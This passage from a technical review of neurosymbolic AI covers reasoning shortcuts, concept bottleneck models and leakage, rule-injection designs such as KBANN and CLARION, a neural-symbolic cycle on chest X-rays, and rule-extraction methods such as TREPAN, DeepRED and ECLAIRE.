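The same ambiguity arises in driving. BDD-OIA is a collection of dashcam images of real traffic. For each image, a system has to decide whether the car may move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The rules connect these actions to 21 yes-or-no concepts, and they require the car to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that outputs "red light" for either one still stops at the right times, but it wrongly explains a stop for a pedestrian as a stop for a red light.

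Engineers might then reuse the network in an ambulance and add a rule that allows the ambulance to pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would follow its rules correctly but drive on even with people in the road.

Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA in several ways. The table gives average F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are lowered by both false alarms and misses. The entropy term encourages the network to use all the values of its concepts.

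| Training signal | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions and entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Actions, concept labels and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The system with the worst concepts chose actions better than either system with concept labels. Shortcuts explain only part of the gap between 39.4 and 100. A network trained only to recognise the concepts, with full labels, scored 60.3, so many of these concepts are hard to recognise or badly labelled. The difference of about 21 points between that network and the one trained on actions alone is a better estimate of the damage from shortcuts.

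Shortcuts do not reduce accuracy on the original task, and the outputs still obey the rules, so someone who needs only correct, rule-abiding answers on familiar data can ignore them. They do undermine explanations, reuse in new tasks and formal proofs, which cover only the symbols, as with the braking rule.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In the restricted sums, labelling images of 2 is enough, because a = 2 forces b = 3 and c = 4. Other tasks need far more labels. One example is a task with three bits, where the answer is whether the number of 1s is odd. Four combinations of bits lead to each of the two answers, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 assignments fit. By the formulas of Marconato and colleagues, an unrestricted network needs concept labels for all eight combinations before only the intended assignment remains. The labelling needed grows in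 proportion to the number of combinations, which doubles with every additional yes-or-no concept.

Some newer methods aim to use fewer labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) gives the network a few labelled examples, or prototypes, and has it classify inputs by their closeness to each one. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled example per concept. The prototype approach depends on inputs with the same concept clustering in the network's internal representation, which is easier to achieve with digits than with street scenes. In the overview's comparison of remedies, dense concept labels and prototypes each prevented all shortcuts on the digit tasks and on two tasks with geometric shapes, but neither did on BDD-OIA.

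A second task can remove shortcuts without any concept labels. Suppose the system must also give the products 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8. The reading (3, 2, 3) gives 6 and 9, and (4, 1, 2) gives 4 and 8, so each gets one product wrong. In an experiment with three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog's concept score was 0 after training on sums alone, 37.6 after training on products alone, and 99.8 after training on both. This method requires finding a suitable second task and collecting its answers. In one example from the overview, asking which digit is larger removes one shortcut but leaves another.

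*Reconstruction* adds a second network that has to redraw the input from the concepts. This helps prevent shortcuts that merge different concepts. Under (3, 2, 3), images of 2 and 4 both become 3, and under (4, 1, 2), images of 1 and 3 both become 1, so the concept doesn't determine which digit the second network should draw. Reconstruction doesn't prevent shortcuts that only swap concepts. In the three-bit task, it leaves 4! × 4! = 576 of the 65,536 assignments. Redrawing a street from a list of concepts is also much harder than redrawing a digit.

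None of these aids was reliable alone in a harder version of digit addition, with only 16 of the 100 pairs in training. DeepProbLog scored 0.1 on concepts without any of them, and still 0.1 when reconstruction, the entropy term or labels for some of the concepts were used alone. With all three together, it scored 96.2. The same combination brought Logic Tensor Networks to 98.5 but the semantic-loss system only to 47.2.

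Changing how the network connects to the logic may also help. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) matched each network output to exactly one logical statement, whereas earlier methods passed on soft probabilities. This significantly reduced shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks.

Renaming the concepts after training takes less effort, but it works only if the network has shuffled the labels without merging any concepts. If the network labels every 4 as 8 and every 8 as 4, a person can swap the names back, but if it labels both 1 and 3 as 1, renaming can't separate them.

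Pretrained vision models can also reduce the number of human labels needed. A model trained on huge numbers of captioned images has probably already learned to distinguish pedestrians from traffic lights, so engineers can use it to label concepts or build on its internal representations. The overview cites 2025 tests in which such models misidentified some basic visual concepts, and warns that their errors would add noise to training. Newer models may do better, but engineers would still have to check a sample of the labels against human ones.

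### Using disagreement as a warning

Designers who can't remove the shortcuts can still try to find out which concepts are affected. In *BEARS*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train several concept networks that all give correct answers, with a term in the objective that pushes them towards different concepts, and then average their outputs. The networks disagree only on concepts that the task leaves ambiguous.

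For the restricted sums, an ideal ensemble would contain one network for each of the three readings. All three would agree on images of 0 and 1. For an image of a 2, averaging their predictions would give 2, 3 and 4 a probability of one third each, so the user would know not to rely on that concept.

The system has to average over whole readings, each of which assigns a digit to each image. For images of a 2 and a 3, the networks output (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1), which all add up to 5. If the system averaged each image separately and treated the results as independent, it would spread its probability over nine pairs, only three of which add up to 5. The probability of 5 would then fall from 1 to one third. So a single network that treats its concepts as independent generally can't express the ambiguity without making its answers worse.

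Marconato and colleagues report that BEARS improves concept calibration for three kinds of hybrid on four datasets, including a driving task. BEARS needs no concept labels, but it requires several networks, typically five to ten. NeSyDM, a more recent method described in the overview, replaces the ensemble with one diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step, and it matches or improves on BEARS in calibration. Neither method corrects the meaning of a concept by itself, but both can direct a human annotator to the most uncertain concepts, so fewer labels are needed.

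### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* uses concept labels from the start. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes it as two functions in sequence. An encoder turns the input x into concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and a classifier turns the scores into an answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). The classifier usually takes a weighted sum of the scores, using learned weights, so users can see how much each concept contributed to the answer. They can also correct a wrong score and rerun the classifier.

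The design resembles a vertical one with learned weights in place of the programmer's rules. Learning both levels creates more room for error, since the concepts and the rule can be wrong together. The overview gives the example of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd, with training pairs of the types even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. A model could score even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtract the second score from the first. This gives the right answer, 0 or 1, for all three types, but it gives −1 for an even–odd pair. Every concept in this model is correct, so concept labels would not have exposed the faulty rule.

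Accurate concepts can also carry information that their names do not cover, a problem known as *leakage*. Suppose a car has to brake early for pedestrians on wet roads and normally on dry ones, but its only concept is "pedestrian". The encoder can learn to score pedestrians at 0.99 on wet roads and 0.80 on dry ones, and the classifier can learn to brake early above 0.9. Both scores count as a "yes", so the concept is 100% accurate. A user would see that the car braked early because of a pedestrian, with no mention of the wet road.

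*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives another example of this problem. A model that classifies people as male or female improves its answers by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

Leakage also interferes with human corrections. Suppose the encoder misses a pedestrian on a dry road and gives a score of 0.10. A person corrects the score to 1, meaning "there is a pedestrian". The classifier treats anything above 0.9 as a pedestrian on a wet road, so the car brakes early. The correction was true, but it caused the wrong response because the classifier had learned to use the pedestrian score to tell whether the road was wet.

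### Measuring leakage

*CBM-Bench* (2026), a November 2026 guide to evaluating these models, measures leakage by comparing each predicted concept with its true value:

leakage of concept i = max(0, I(cᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ*, y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, in bits. I(cᵢ, y) is the number of bits by which the predicted concept reduces it, and I(cᵢ*, y) is the same for the true concept. The score is therefore the share of the uncertainty that the predicted concept removes beyond what the true concept removes. In the braking example, suppose every test image contains a pedestrian and half the roads are wet. The true concept is always "yes", so it gives no information about how to brake. The predicted concept removes all the uncertainty, so its leakage is 1, the maximum.

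A companion measure makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts, testing whether their predicted values carry more information about each other than their true values do. *CBM-Bench* also measures purity, which is whether each true concept has one predicted concept that matches it clearly better than the other predicted concepts do.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives figures for four designs, from one training run each. The designs are the standard model, probabilistic models (ProbCBM), energy-based models (ECBM) and concept embedding models (CEM), which represent each concept by a vector.

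| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model seems almost free of leakage, but only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores do not need to carry extra information about the answer. A low leakage score therefore supports an explanation only if the answer depends on the concepts. The smaller differences in the table may also be noise, since there was only one run per design.

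The information terms are estimates. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a related measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage. The measure showed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the classifier they used to estimate it.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the classifier can reduce leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such "hard" models. In the braking example, rounding removes the difference between 0.99 and 0.80, which was the car's only information about the road surface. If half the roads are wet, the car brakes correctly for half the pedestrians.

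This loss is the main argument for tolerating some leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that several designs deliberately give the classifier a second route to the image, and that closing this route can substantially reduce performance. The trade-off is sharpest when the list of concepts leaves out something the task requires. Adding "wet road" to the list would let the car brake correctly and explain why, but someone would first have to notice the concept was missing and label the images for it.

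## Horizontal designs: the same knowledge in weights and in rules

A horizontal design holds the same knowledge in a network and in rules, so the rules can explain the part that a vertical design leaves opaque. The explanation is valid only while the rules and the network agree, and further training can make them differ.

### Writing rules into weights

KBANN, which Towell and Shavlik developed with colleagues in the early 1990s, turns each rule into a unit of a network. The unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias. It then squeezes the total s into a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For the rule "A if B and C", KBANN uses two weights of 4 and a bias of −6:

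A = σ(4·B + 4·C − 6)

If B and C both hold, the total is 2 and the output is 0.88. If only one holds, the total is −2 and the output is 0.12. If neither holds, the output is 0.002. If outputs above 0.5 count as true, the unit computes "and".

A condition with "not" gets a weight of −4 and does not change the bias, so the braking rule, "P and M and not F", becomes σ(4·P + 4·M − 4·F − 6). With a pedestrian, a moving car and no fence, the output is 0.88, and a fence lowers it to 0.12. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, an extra unit with a bias of −2 combines them with "or". The output of one rule can be an input to the next, so a set of rules becomes a network with several layers.

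The translation is approximate, because a true statement gets a value of 0.88 instead of 1. An "and" unit whose two inputs are both 0.88 gives 0.74. Another "and" unit whose two inputs are both 0.74 gives 0.48, which counts as false even though every condition holds. Doubling the weights and biases prevents this, but pushes the units towards the flat ends of the logistic function, where training changes them more slowly.

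KBANN next adds connections with weights near zero to inputs that the rules don't mention, so that training can pick up conditions the expert forgot. Backpropagation then adjusts all the weights to fit the data, which can change the logic of the original rules. If the bias in the first example rises from −6 to −3, B alone gives 0.73, and the unit computes "B or C". Its name and connections stay the same, so someone who still reads it as "A if B and C" will be wrong. KBANN therefore ends by extracting revised rules from the trained weights.

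KBANN uses propositional rules, which have no variables, to determine the network's structure. The method in *Augmenting Neural Networks with First-order Logic* (2019) keeps an existing network's design and uses rules with variables to adjust layers that already have a readable meaning.

### Using rules as a teacher

Rules can also enter a network through its training targets. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, trained a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" that obeys the rules more closely. The teacher is the student's own output, adjusted by this formula:

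q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp(−Cλ(1 − r(x, y)))

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the student gives to answer y for input x, and q(y|x) is the teacher's probability. r(x, y) measures how well the answer satisfies the rule, from 0 to 1. λ is the confidence in the rule, and C sets the overall strength of the adjustment. The adjustment reduces an answer's weight unless the answer satisfies the rule completely.

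Suppose the student gives a film review a 0.4 probability of being positive, the rule favours "positive", and Cλ is 2. "Positive" keeps its weight of 0.4, while "negative" falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × e^(−2), or about 0.08. Rescaling the two weights to add up to 1 gives the teacher's probability for "positive", which is 0.40/0.48, or about 0.83.

The student then trains to minimize a weighted sum of its distance from the correct label and its distance from the teacher's output. The weight on the teacher's term starts at zero, because a teacher built from an untrained network is not yet a useful guide, and grows during training.

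For film and product reviews, the rule was that a sentence of the form "A but B" has the sentiment of B, so "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" should count as positive. The rule depends on the network's classification of the second clause, so a misclassified clause pushes the whole sentence towards the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues partly attribute the weaker result of another method they tried to this problem. With that method, the network alone was only 85.1% accurate.

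On a standard test set of 1,821 film-review sentences, accuracy was 87.2% without the rule, 88.8% for the student and 89.3% for the teacher. The student's gain amounts to about 29 more sentences classified correctly. The gains on two other review datasets were between 0.3 and 1.0 percentage points. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer re-tested the method in 2018, averaging over many random starting points, and found that the rule did not improve the student's accuracy.

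A second task was to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. Its rules excluded impossible sequences of labels and favoured giving the same type to matching items in a list. The F1 score rose from 89.55 to 91.18 for the teacher, but only to 89.93 for the student, which works without the rules. The student therefore kept less than a quarter of the gain. The teacher can choose the labels for a whole sentence together, while the student labels each word mostly separately.

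### Learning rules from successful actions

KBANN and the teacher method both start from hand-written rules. CLARION, a computer model of the human mind by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, can also acquire rules from its own behaviour. It has an implicit level, made of neural networks, and an explicit level, made of rules. Sun proposed in 1994 that the mind has two such levels whose knowledge "overlaps substantially" (quoted in *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models*). According to Sun, the knowledge is duplicated because the two levels can do more together than either could alone.

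The implicit level tries actions and learns from their results which ones pay off in which situations. The explicit level builds its rules from the same experience in three steps:

1. **Record.** If an action succeeds and no rule covers it, CLARION stores the situation and the action as a new rule. After a well-timed stop, a car might store "brake if there is a pedestrian, the car is moving, there is no fence and the road is wet".
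2. **Generalise.** If the rule goes on succeeding, CLARION tries a broader version. It might drop "the road is wet" and find that the rule works as well on dry roads.
3. **Narrow.** If a rule starts to fail, CLARION adds a condition or deletes the rule. A car that had also dropped "there is no fence" would stop needlessly beside fences, and the condition would return.

Knowledge also moves from rules into the network's weights. If an instructor supplies a rule, the rule guides the system's actions, and the network gradually learns the skill by practising it.

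CLARION's rules describe which actions worked and are not translated from the network's weights, so the network may have chosen those actions for other reasons. For example, if the network brakes for dark shapes and most dark shapes are pedestrians, the explicit level can learn a sound rule about pedestrians while the network still brakes for shadows.

Sun and colleagues compared CLARION with people learning several skills, including pressing keys in response to a repeating sequence of signals, controlling a simulated factory, solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and using sonar to steer a vessel through a simulated minefield. In the minefield task, people did better when they had to put their reasoning into words, and worse when a second task distracted them. The model reproduced both effects when the researchers made rule learning easier or harder. These matches support CLARION as an account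 of human learning, but they don't show how closely its rules describe its networks.

The simulations also suggest that intuition is not always faster than reasoning, contrary to popular belief. According to *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models*, implicit processes are generally faster for procedural skills, such as steering, but not for declarative knowledge, such as facts.

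### A readable learner and a fast one

In the conference proceedings edited by Goertzel and colleagues, Kolonin relies on that idea in proposing to pair a readable form of knowledge with a faster network. Kolonin tested both kinds of learner on "self-pong", a game in which a single player moves a racket left or right, or leaves it in place, to return a bouncing ball. The player receives a negative signal when the ball hits the floor and a positive one when the racket hits the ball or, in a harder version, when the ball then reaches the ceiling.

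Kolonin tried three learners on boards from 2 × 4 to 8 × 10 squares:

- The *sequential* learner stores whole sequences of positions and moves that ended in success. It looks for a stored sequence that matches the current play and copies the next move, or moves at random if it finds none. A person can read these sequences.
- The *state-action* learner is a three-layer network that links positions to moves. After each success, it strengthens the links for every position and move since the previous signal.
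- The *change-action* learner works in the same way but links moves to changes of position, so it can distinguish a rising ball from a falling one.

All of them eventually played without missing the ball. Replacing the stored sequences with a network made play much faster to compute but slowed learning slightly. Delaying the reward slowed learning by about 10 to 15%. Weakening the network's links after a miss reduced accuracy considerably, and in some cases the network failed to learn at all. Kolonin also found that the learners failed on larger boards with longer delays.

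The results fit the premise that the readable form learns faster and the network acts faster, at least in a game with no more than 80 squares. They do not test the horizontal design, because Kolonin ran the learners separately and did not translate stored sequences into network weights or the reverse. The sequential learner is also only partly readable. A person can follow each stored game, but a long list of games is not a general rule such as "move towards the place where the ball will land".

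### The neurosymbolic cycle on chest X-rays

The neurosymbolic cycle includes the translation that Kolonin left untested. An early version appears in *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, where a symbolic system supplies partial expert knowledge to a network that then trains on raw data. d'Avila Garcez now proposes to repeat the cycle many times on small parts of a network while they are still training: "learn a little, reason a little, repeat". d'Avila Garcez expects this to produce smaller networks that need less data, but acknowledges that repetition does not guarantee a better picture of the real world.

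In *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle* (2023), Ngan, Phelan and colleagues at City, University of London, and Fujitsu tested the cycle on chest X-rays. They trained a network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They used 400 training images and 80 validation images, half of them healthy.

The researchers extracted rules from the network's last convolutional layer, which contains 512 kernels, or filters that respond to visual patterns. They counted a kernel as "on" for an image if its total activity was above its average for the training images. They then fitted a small decision tree to predict the network's answer from which kernels were on. The tree used only five kernels and matched the network's answer on 98.2% of the training images.

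They used a second model to locate nine anatomical regions in each image, and named a kernel after a region if the kernel's activity overlapped that region in most images. The number of kernels they could name depended on how much overlap they required. They named 99 in 2023, and 184 in a later study that used looser thresholds on what appears to be the same network.

In *From explanation to intervention* (Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2024), a medical professional reviewed the five kernels in the tree. One responded to the outline of the heart, one to the upper mediastinum (the central part of the upper chest) and two to the right collarbone. The fifth matched no region. The reviewer saw no connection between the fluid and the last three kernels, and replaced them with two for the hila, where airways and blood vessels enter the lungs. One rule in the edited tree diagnoses effusion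 if the upper-mediastinum kernel is off, the left-hilum kernel is on and the right-hilum kernel is off.

To complete the cycle, the researchers trained a student network to imitate the edited tree, without showing it the correct labels. The table gives the results.

| Model | Accuracy, training images | Accuracy, validation images | Fidelity to the original network, training images |
|---|---|---|---|
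| Original network | 96.2% | 92.5% | – |
| Extracted tree | 94.5% | 92.5% | 98.2% |
| Tree after the expert's edits | 94.8% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Student of the edited tree | 93.5% | 93.8% | not reported |

Each validation image accounts for 1.25 percentage points, so the validation scores differ by a single image. The edits made the tree more medically plausible without visibly reducing its accuracy, but the results don't show that they made it more accurate.

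Fidelity fell because the first tree describes what the network does, while the edited tree describes what an expert thinks it should do. But the drop was small, and a third tree, which used a different kernel for the heart, still had a fidelity of 96.8%. Three trees with different kernels can imitate the network almost equally well, so high fidelity doesn't establish which kernels the network relies on.

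The trees also replace only the last part of the network, so they still need all the layers that detect patterns in the image. To find out what activates a kernel, the researchers compared its activity with measurements of image texture. The heart kernel became more active as the texture around the heart became more uniform. This fits a sign radiologists look for, since fluid blurs the heart's outline. But it is a correlation, and the link from pixels to kernel is still implicit knowledge.

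### What the retrained network learned

Repeating the cycle can test whether the expert's rules remain in the new network. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Distillation into Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2024) trained smaller student networks, with 14.7 million adjustable parameters compared with 33.6 million in the original. The students had only four kernels in their last convolutional layer, to match the four the expert had approved.

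One student learned to reproduce only the teacher's answers, while another also learned to reproduce the activity of the four approved kernels. On the training images, both had an accuracy of 94.0% and a fidelity of 99.3%. On the validation images, the first scored 87.5% and the second 92.5%. The gap is four images out of 80, which is weak evidence that copying the kernels helps. But it shows that students with the same fidelity on training images can behave differently on new ones.

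Ngan and colleagues then extracted rules from the student that had copied the kernels, and these differed from the rules used to train it. The extracted rules depended mainly on the kernels for the heart and the upper mediastinum, which the tree had used before the expert added the two kernels for the hila. The training objective rewarded correct answers and correct kernel activity, but it did nothing to preserve the structure of the rules. The edited tree would therefore not have described the student accurately, even if an expert had approved it.

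The same study also combined kernels from two networks. A student that took its heart kernel from the second network reached 93.8% accuracy on the validation images. Adding a kernel for the windpipe instead gave 90.0%, and the rules extracted afterwards made little use of it. The tree extracted from the second network matched that network's output on 97.3% of the training images. On the validation images, the network was 91.3% accurate and the tree 86.3%, so the tree's fidelity there was at most 95%.

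### When the weights and the rules disagree

None of these designs keeps the two forms in agreement automatically. They also differ in which form determines the system's answer.

| Design | What produces the answer | What keeps the forms in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| KBANN | The trained network | Extracting the rules again after training |
| Teacher method, using the student | The student network | Only the pressure of the rules during training |
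| Teacher method, using the teacher | The network's output, adjusted by the rules | Applying the rules to every answer |
| CLARION | Both levels combined | Both levels learn from the same actions |
| Kolonin's proposal | Either form, with the network preferred for speed | Translation, which is untested |
| X-ray cycle | The retrained network | Extracting and reviewing the rules again |

Repeated extraction updates the rules to match the network. After further training, the existing rules count as out of date until someone checks them. Measuring their fidelity again is quick, but if it has dropped, an expert has to review a new set of rules. Applying the rules to every answer is more dependable than using a penalty during training. In the teacher method, however, answers can still break a rule unless its confidence is set to infinity, as Hu and colleagues did for the rules against impossible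 label sequences.

Whether the weights or the rules should take priority depends on where the rule came from. d'Avila Garcez argues that learning should be able to revise rules that the data contradict. That is sensible if the rule is an expert's estimate, such as which parts of an X-ray are informative, but not if it is a requirement, such as "never recommend these two drugs together", which should hold even when the data conflict with it.

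A system that runs both forms can at least detect conflicts and refer them to a person. On the X-ray training images, that person would usually have found the network right. The original network classified 385 of the 400 images correctly and the extracted tree 378, and they disagreed on seven. Since there were only two possible answers, one of them had to be right in each disagreement, so the network was right all seven times. The edited tree classified 379 correctly and disagreed with the network on 12, so the network was right on nine of those and the tree on three.

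This favours the network, but only on images it was trained on. On the validation images, the edited tree got 75 right and the network 74. The expert's objection to the collarbone kernels also didn't depend on accuracy on these images, since a kernel that responds to the collarbone may reflect how the patient was positioned, which can change from one hospital to another. Ngan and colleagues had not yet tested the models on images from a different source, where a disagreement between the network and the expert's rules would matter most.

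## Extracting rules and decision trees from trained classifiers

The X-ray researchers extracted their decision tree from a network they had already trained. Researchers have been developing methods for extracting rules and trees from trained networks since the 1980s, mostly for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. *Black-box* methods, called "pedagogical" in the technical literature, use only the network's inputs and outputs. *Weight-reading* methods, called "decompositional", also use its weights or the activity of its internal units.

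A black-box method works on any classifier, but it does not show how the network behaves on untested inputs. A method that reads the network's weights can use its learned intermediate features, but has to deal with every layer between the input and the answer. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review of 273 studies by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, counts 79 on extraction. It finds that this work has levelled off since 2020 while work on hybrids has grown, and that rules and trees are still the most common form of explanation.

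### Querying the network: TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced the black-box method TREPAN in 1996. It builds a decision tree in five steps:

1. It runs the training examples through the network and replaces their labels with the network's answers.
2. It chooses which branch of the tree to grow next.
3. It generates new inputs that belong on that branch and has the network label them.
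4. It splits the branch with the test that best separates the classes.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until every branch is nearly uniform or the tree reaches a size limit.

In step 2, TREPAN picks the branch with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at a branch, and fidelity is how often the tree matches the network on those inputs. Suppose 40% of inputs reach one branch, where the tree matches the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it matches 70% of the time. Multiplying each branch's reach by its rate of disagreement gives 0.02 and 0.03. TREPAN therefore grows the second branch first, because it contains more of the tree's errors even though fewer inputs reach it.

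Step 3 solves a problem with ordinary tree learners, which have less data to work with after each split. One of the test datasets describes 303 heart patients, so after four rounds of splitting, a branch contains about 19 patients on average, too few to choose a good split. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 inputs before each split and makes up the shortfall with artificial ones. If a branch contains patients over 60 with high blood pressure, each artificial patient meets those two conditions and has random values for everything else.

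TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, according to how common that value is in the training data. It can therefore produce combinations that no real patient has, such as a 75-year-old with the maximum heart rate of a 20-year-old. Part of the tree may then describe how the network classifies these unrealistic cases.

The tests in the tree can be *m-of-n* conditions, such as "at least two of these three symptoms are present". TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others as long as they improve the split. It turns a branch into a leaf when, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the inputs there get the same answer. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik also limited each tree to 15 tests.

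TREPAN was tested on diagnosing heart disease, predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes, and recognising two kinds of DNA sequence. Its trees gave the same answer as the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. They were 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the networks, but more accurate than trees that two standard programs learned directly from the data. For heart disease, the network scored 84.5%, the TREPAN tree 81.8% and a tree from the standard program C4.5 71.0%. The TREPAN trees were also smaller, averaging 10 tests on the largest dataset, compared with 155 for C4.5.

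Fidelity was lowest, at 85.7%, for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The tree was right 87.6% of the time and the network 90.6%. Since there are only two possible answers, this means the tree repeated about 40% of the network's mistakes, so someone using it to look for the network's faults would have missed most of them.

### Reading the weights: M-of-N extraction

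A unit with three yes-or-no inputs, weights of 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0, and a threshold of 6 is active when at least two inputs are true. Any two inputs together contribute at least 7.9, while a single input contributes at most 4.1.

Older weight-reading methods search for every combination of inputs that exceeds the threshold. Here they would find the three rules "A and B", "A and C", and "B and C". If a unit needs any five of ten inputs, the same search gives 252 rules. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that such lists often express a single "m of n" condition, and designed a method to find it directly. Their method is the extraction step of KBANN, the system from the previous section that turns rules into a network and trains it.

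The method has six steps:

1. Group the weights that enter each unit by size.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group, which is 4.0 in the example.
3. Delete groups that can't affect whether the unit is active.
4. Retrain the thresholds, with the weights fixed, to make up for these changes.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
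6. Where possible, simplify this to a rule without weights.

To illustrate step 3, suppose the example unit has four more inputs, each with a weight of 0.3. They add at most 1.2, so one strong input plus all four weak ones gives 5.2, which is below 6. Two strong inputs exceed 6 on their own. The weak inputs therefore never affect the unit's behaviour, and the method can delete them. If their weights were 0.6, one strong input plus all four weak ones would give 6.4, so deleting them could change the unit's behaviour. The method would then delete them only if no training example depended on them.

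Step 6 sometimes produces several rules. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that is active when

5.1 × (number true of B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true of X, Y, Z) > 10

This is equivalent to three rules: two of the first group, one of the first and two of the second, or all three of the second. The method keeps the weighted version of a rule if simplifying it would take more than five new rules.

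The method assumes that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off. It also assumes that training has not changed what the units mean, since the extracted rules reuse the names from the original rules. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually stable in their networks, but the units in an ordinary network have no such names.

They tested the method on recognising promoters and on finding splice junctions, the points where cells cut and rejoin genetic sequences. On training examples, the extracted rules matched the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. The older search's rules matched it 87% and 86% of the time, and there were more than 300 of them for each task. The promoter network began as 14 rules, and the new method returned fewer. On unseen promoter examples, the difference in accuracy between the rules and the network was not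 statistically significant.

As with TREPAN, the rules matched the network less often when it was wrong, giving the same answer only 31% of the time for cutting points and 10% for promoters.

### Working through the layers of a deep network

M-of-N extraction relies on named units. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) removes this requirement and handles networks with any number of layers. It extracts rules from the units' activations, working backwards from the network's output.

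DeepRED first fits a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. This might give the rule "if unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 1 is at most 0.6, the answer is class 1". For each condition in the rule, DeepRED then fits another tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds. It repeats this until it reaches the inputs, then substitutes the rules into one another so that the final rules contain only inputs and answers.

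The substitution makes DeepRED computationally intensive. If there are three ways for unit 2 to exceed 0.5 and four ways for unit 1 to stay at or below 0.6, the single rule above becomes 3 × 4 = 12 rules. Each further layer multiplies the number again. DeepRED deletes rules with contradictory conditions, such as "x is below 0.1 and above 0.2", but the total can still grow exponentially.

Looking inside the network helps most when no single input is informative. One of Zilke and colleagues' tests was parity, the task of determining whether the number of 1s among eight bits is odd. A single bit gives no information about the answer, so a tree learner trained only on inputs and answers needs nearly all 256 combinations. The researchers hand-built a network that computes parity through five hidden layers, and DeepRED successfully extracted rules from it using 150 of the combinations. The hidden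 layers break the problem into smaller steps, which trees can describe more easily.

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, a method that avoids the multiplication. Like DeepRED, ECLAIRE begins with rules that predict the answer from a hidden layer, but it replaces all of a rule's conditions at once instead of one by one. For the rule above, it marks each training example according to whether both conditions hold, then learns rules that predict this mark directly from the inputs. If five rules are enough to predict the mark, the total grows by five.

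ECLAIRE does this for each hidden layer separately and pools the resulting rules. When several rules apply to an input, it decides by a vote among them. Its running time grows only polynomially, and it can process the layers in parallel. However, its final rules don't show how one layer feeds into the next, as DeepRED's intermediate rules do.

*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists results from the ECLAIRE study for a network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, trained to tell gamma rays from background signals in telescope data. A version of DeepRED with a newer tree learner produced 5,143 rules on average over five runs, while ECLAIRE produced 396. Fidelity was almost the same, at 89.3% for DeepRED and 89.4% for ECLAIRE, but ECLAIRE's rules were more accurate, at 84.6% against 78.7%.

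DeepRED's average is misleading. Its standard deviation was 9,799, almost twice the average, which is possible only if one run produced most of the rules. For example, one run with more than 20,000 rules and four with a few hundred each would give about these figures. DeepRED may therefore produce a manageable number of rules most of the time, but users can't rely on it to do so.

### Rules over image filters

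All these methods produce rules about the inputs. Such rules make sense for inputs like blood pressure, but a rule about an image's pixels, such as "if pixel 312 is brighter than 0.5", means nothing to a reader. NeSyFOLD, by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, produces rules about the filters in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, much as the X-ray researchers did.

The method first turns each filter's response into a true-or-false value by comparing it with a threshold, which depends on the filter's average response to the training images and how much that response varies. Each image becomes a list of active and inactive filters. A rule learner called FOLD-SE-M then writes a logic program that predicts the class from this list. Its rules can have exceptions, as in "the room is a bathroom if filter 12 is active, unless filter 40 is too".

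Finally, NeSyFOLD names each filter after the objects that appear where it responds most strongly. It finds these objects using images in which people have outlined and labelled them. If filter 12 mostly responds to sinks and filter 40 to ovens, the rule becomes "the room is a bathroom if there is a sink, unless there is an oven".

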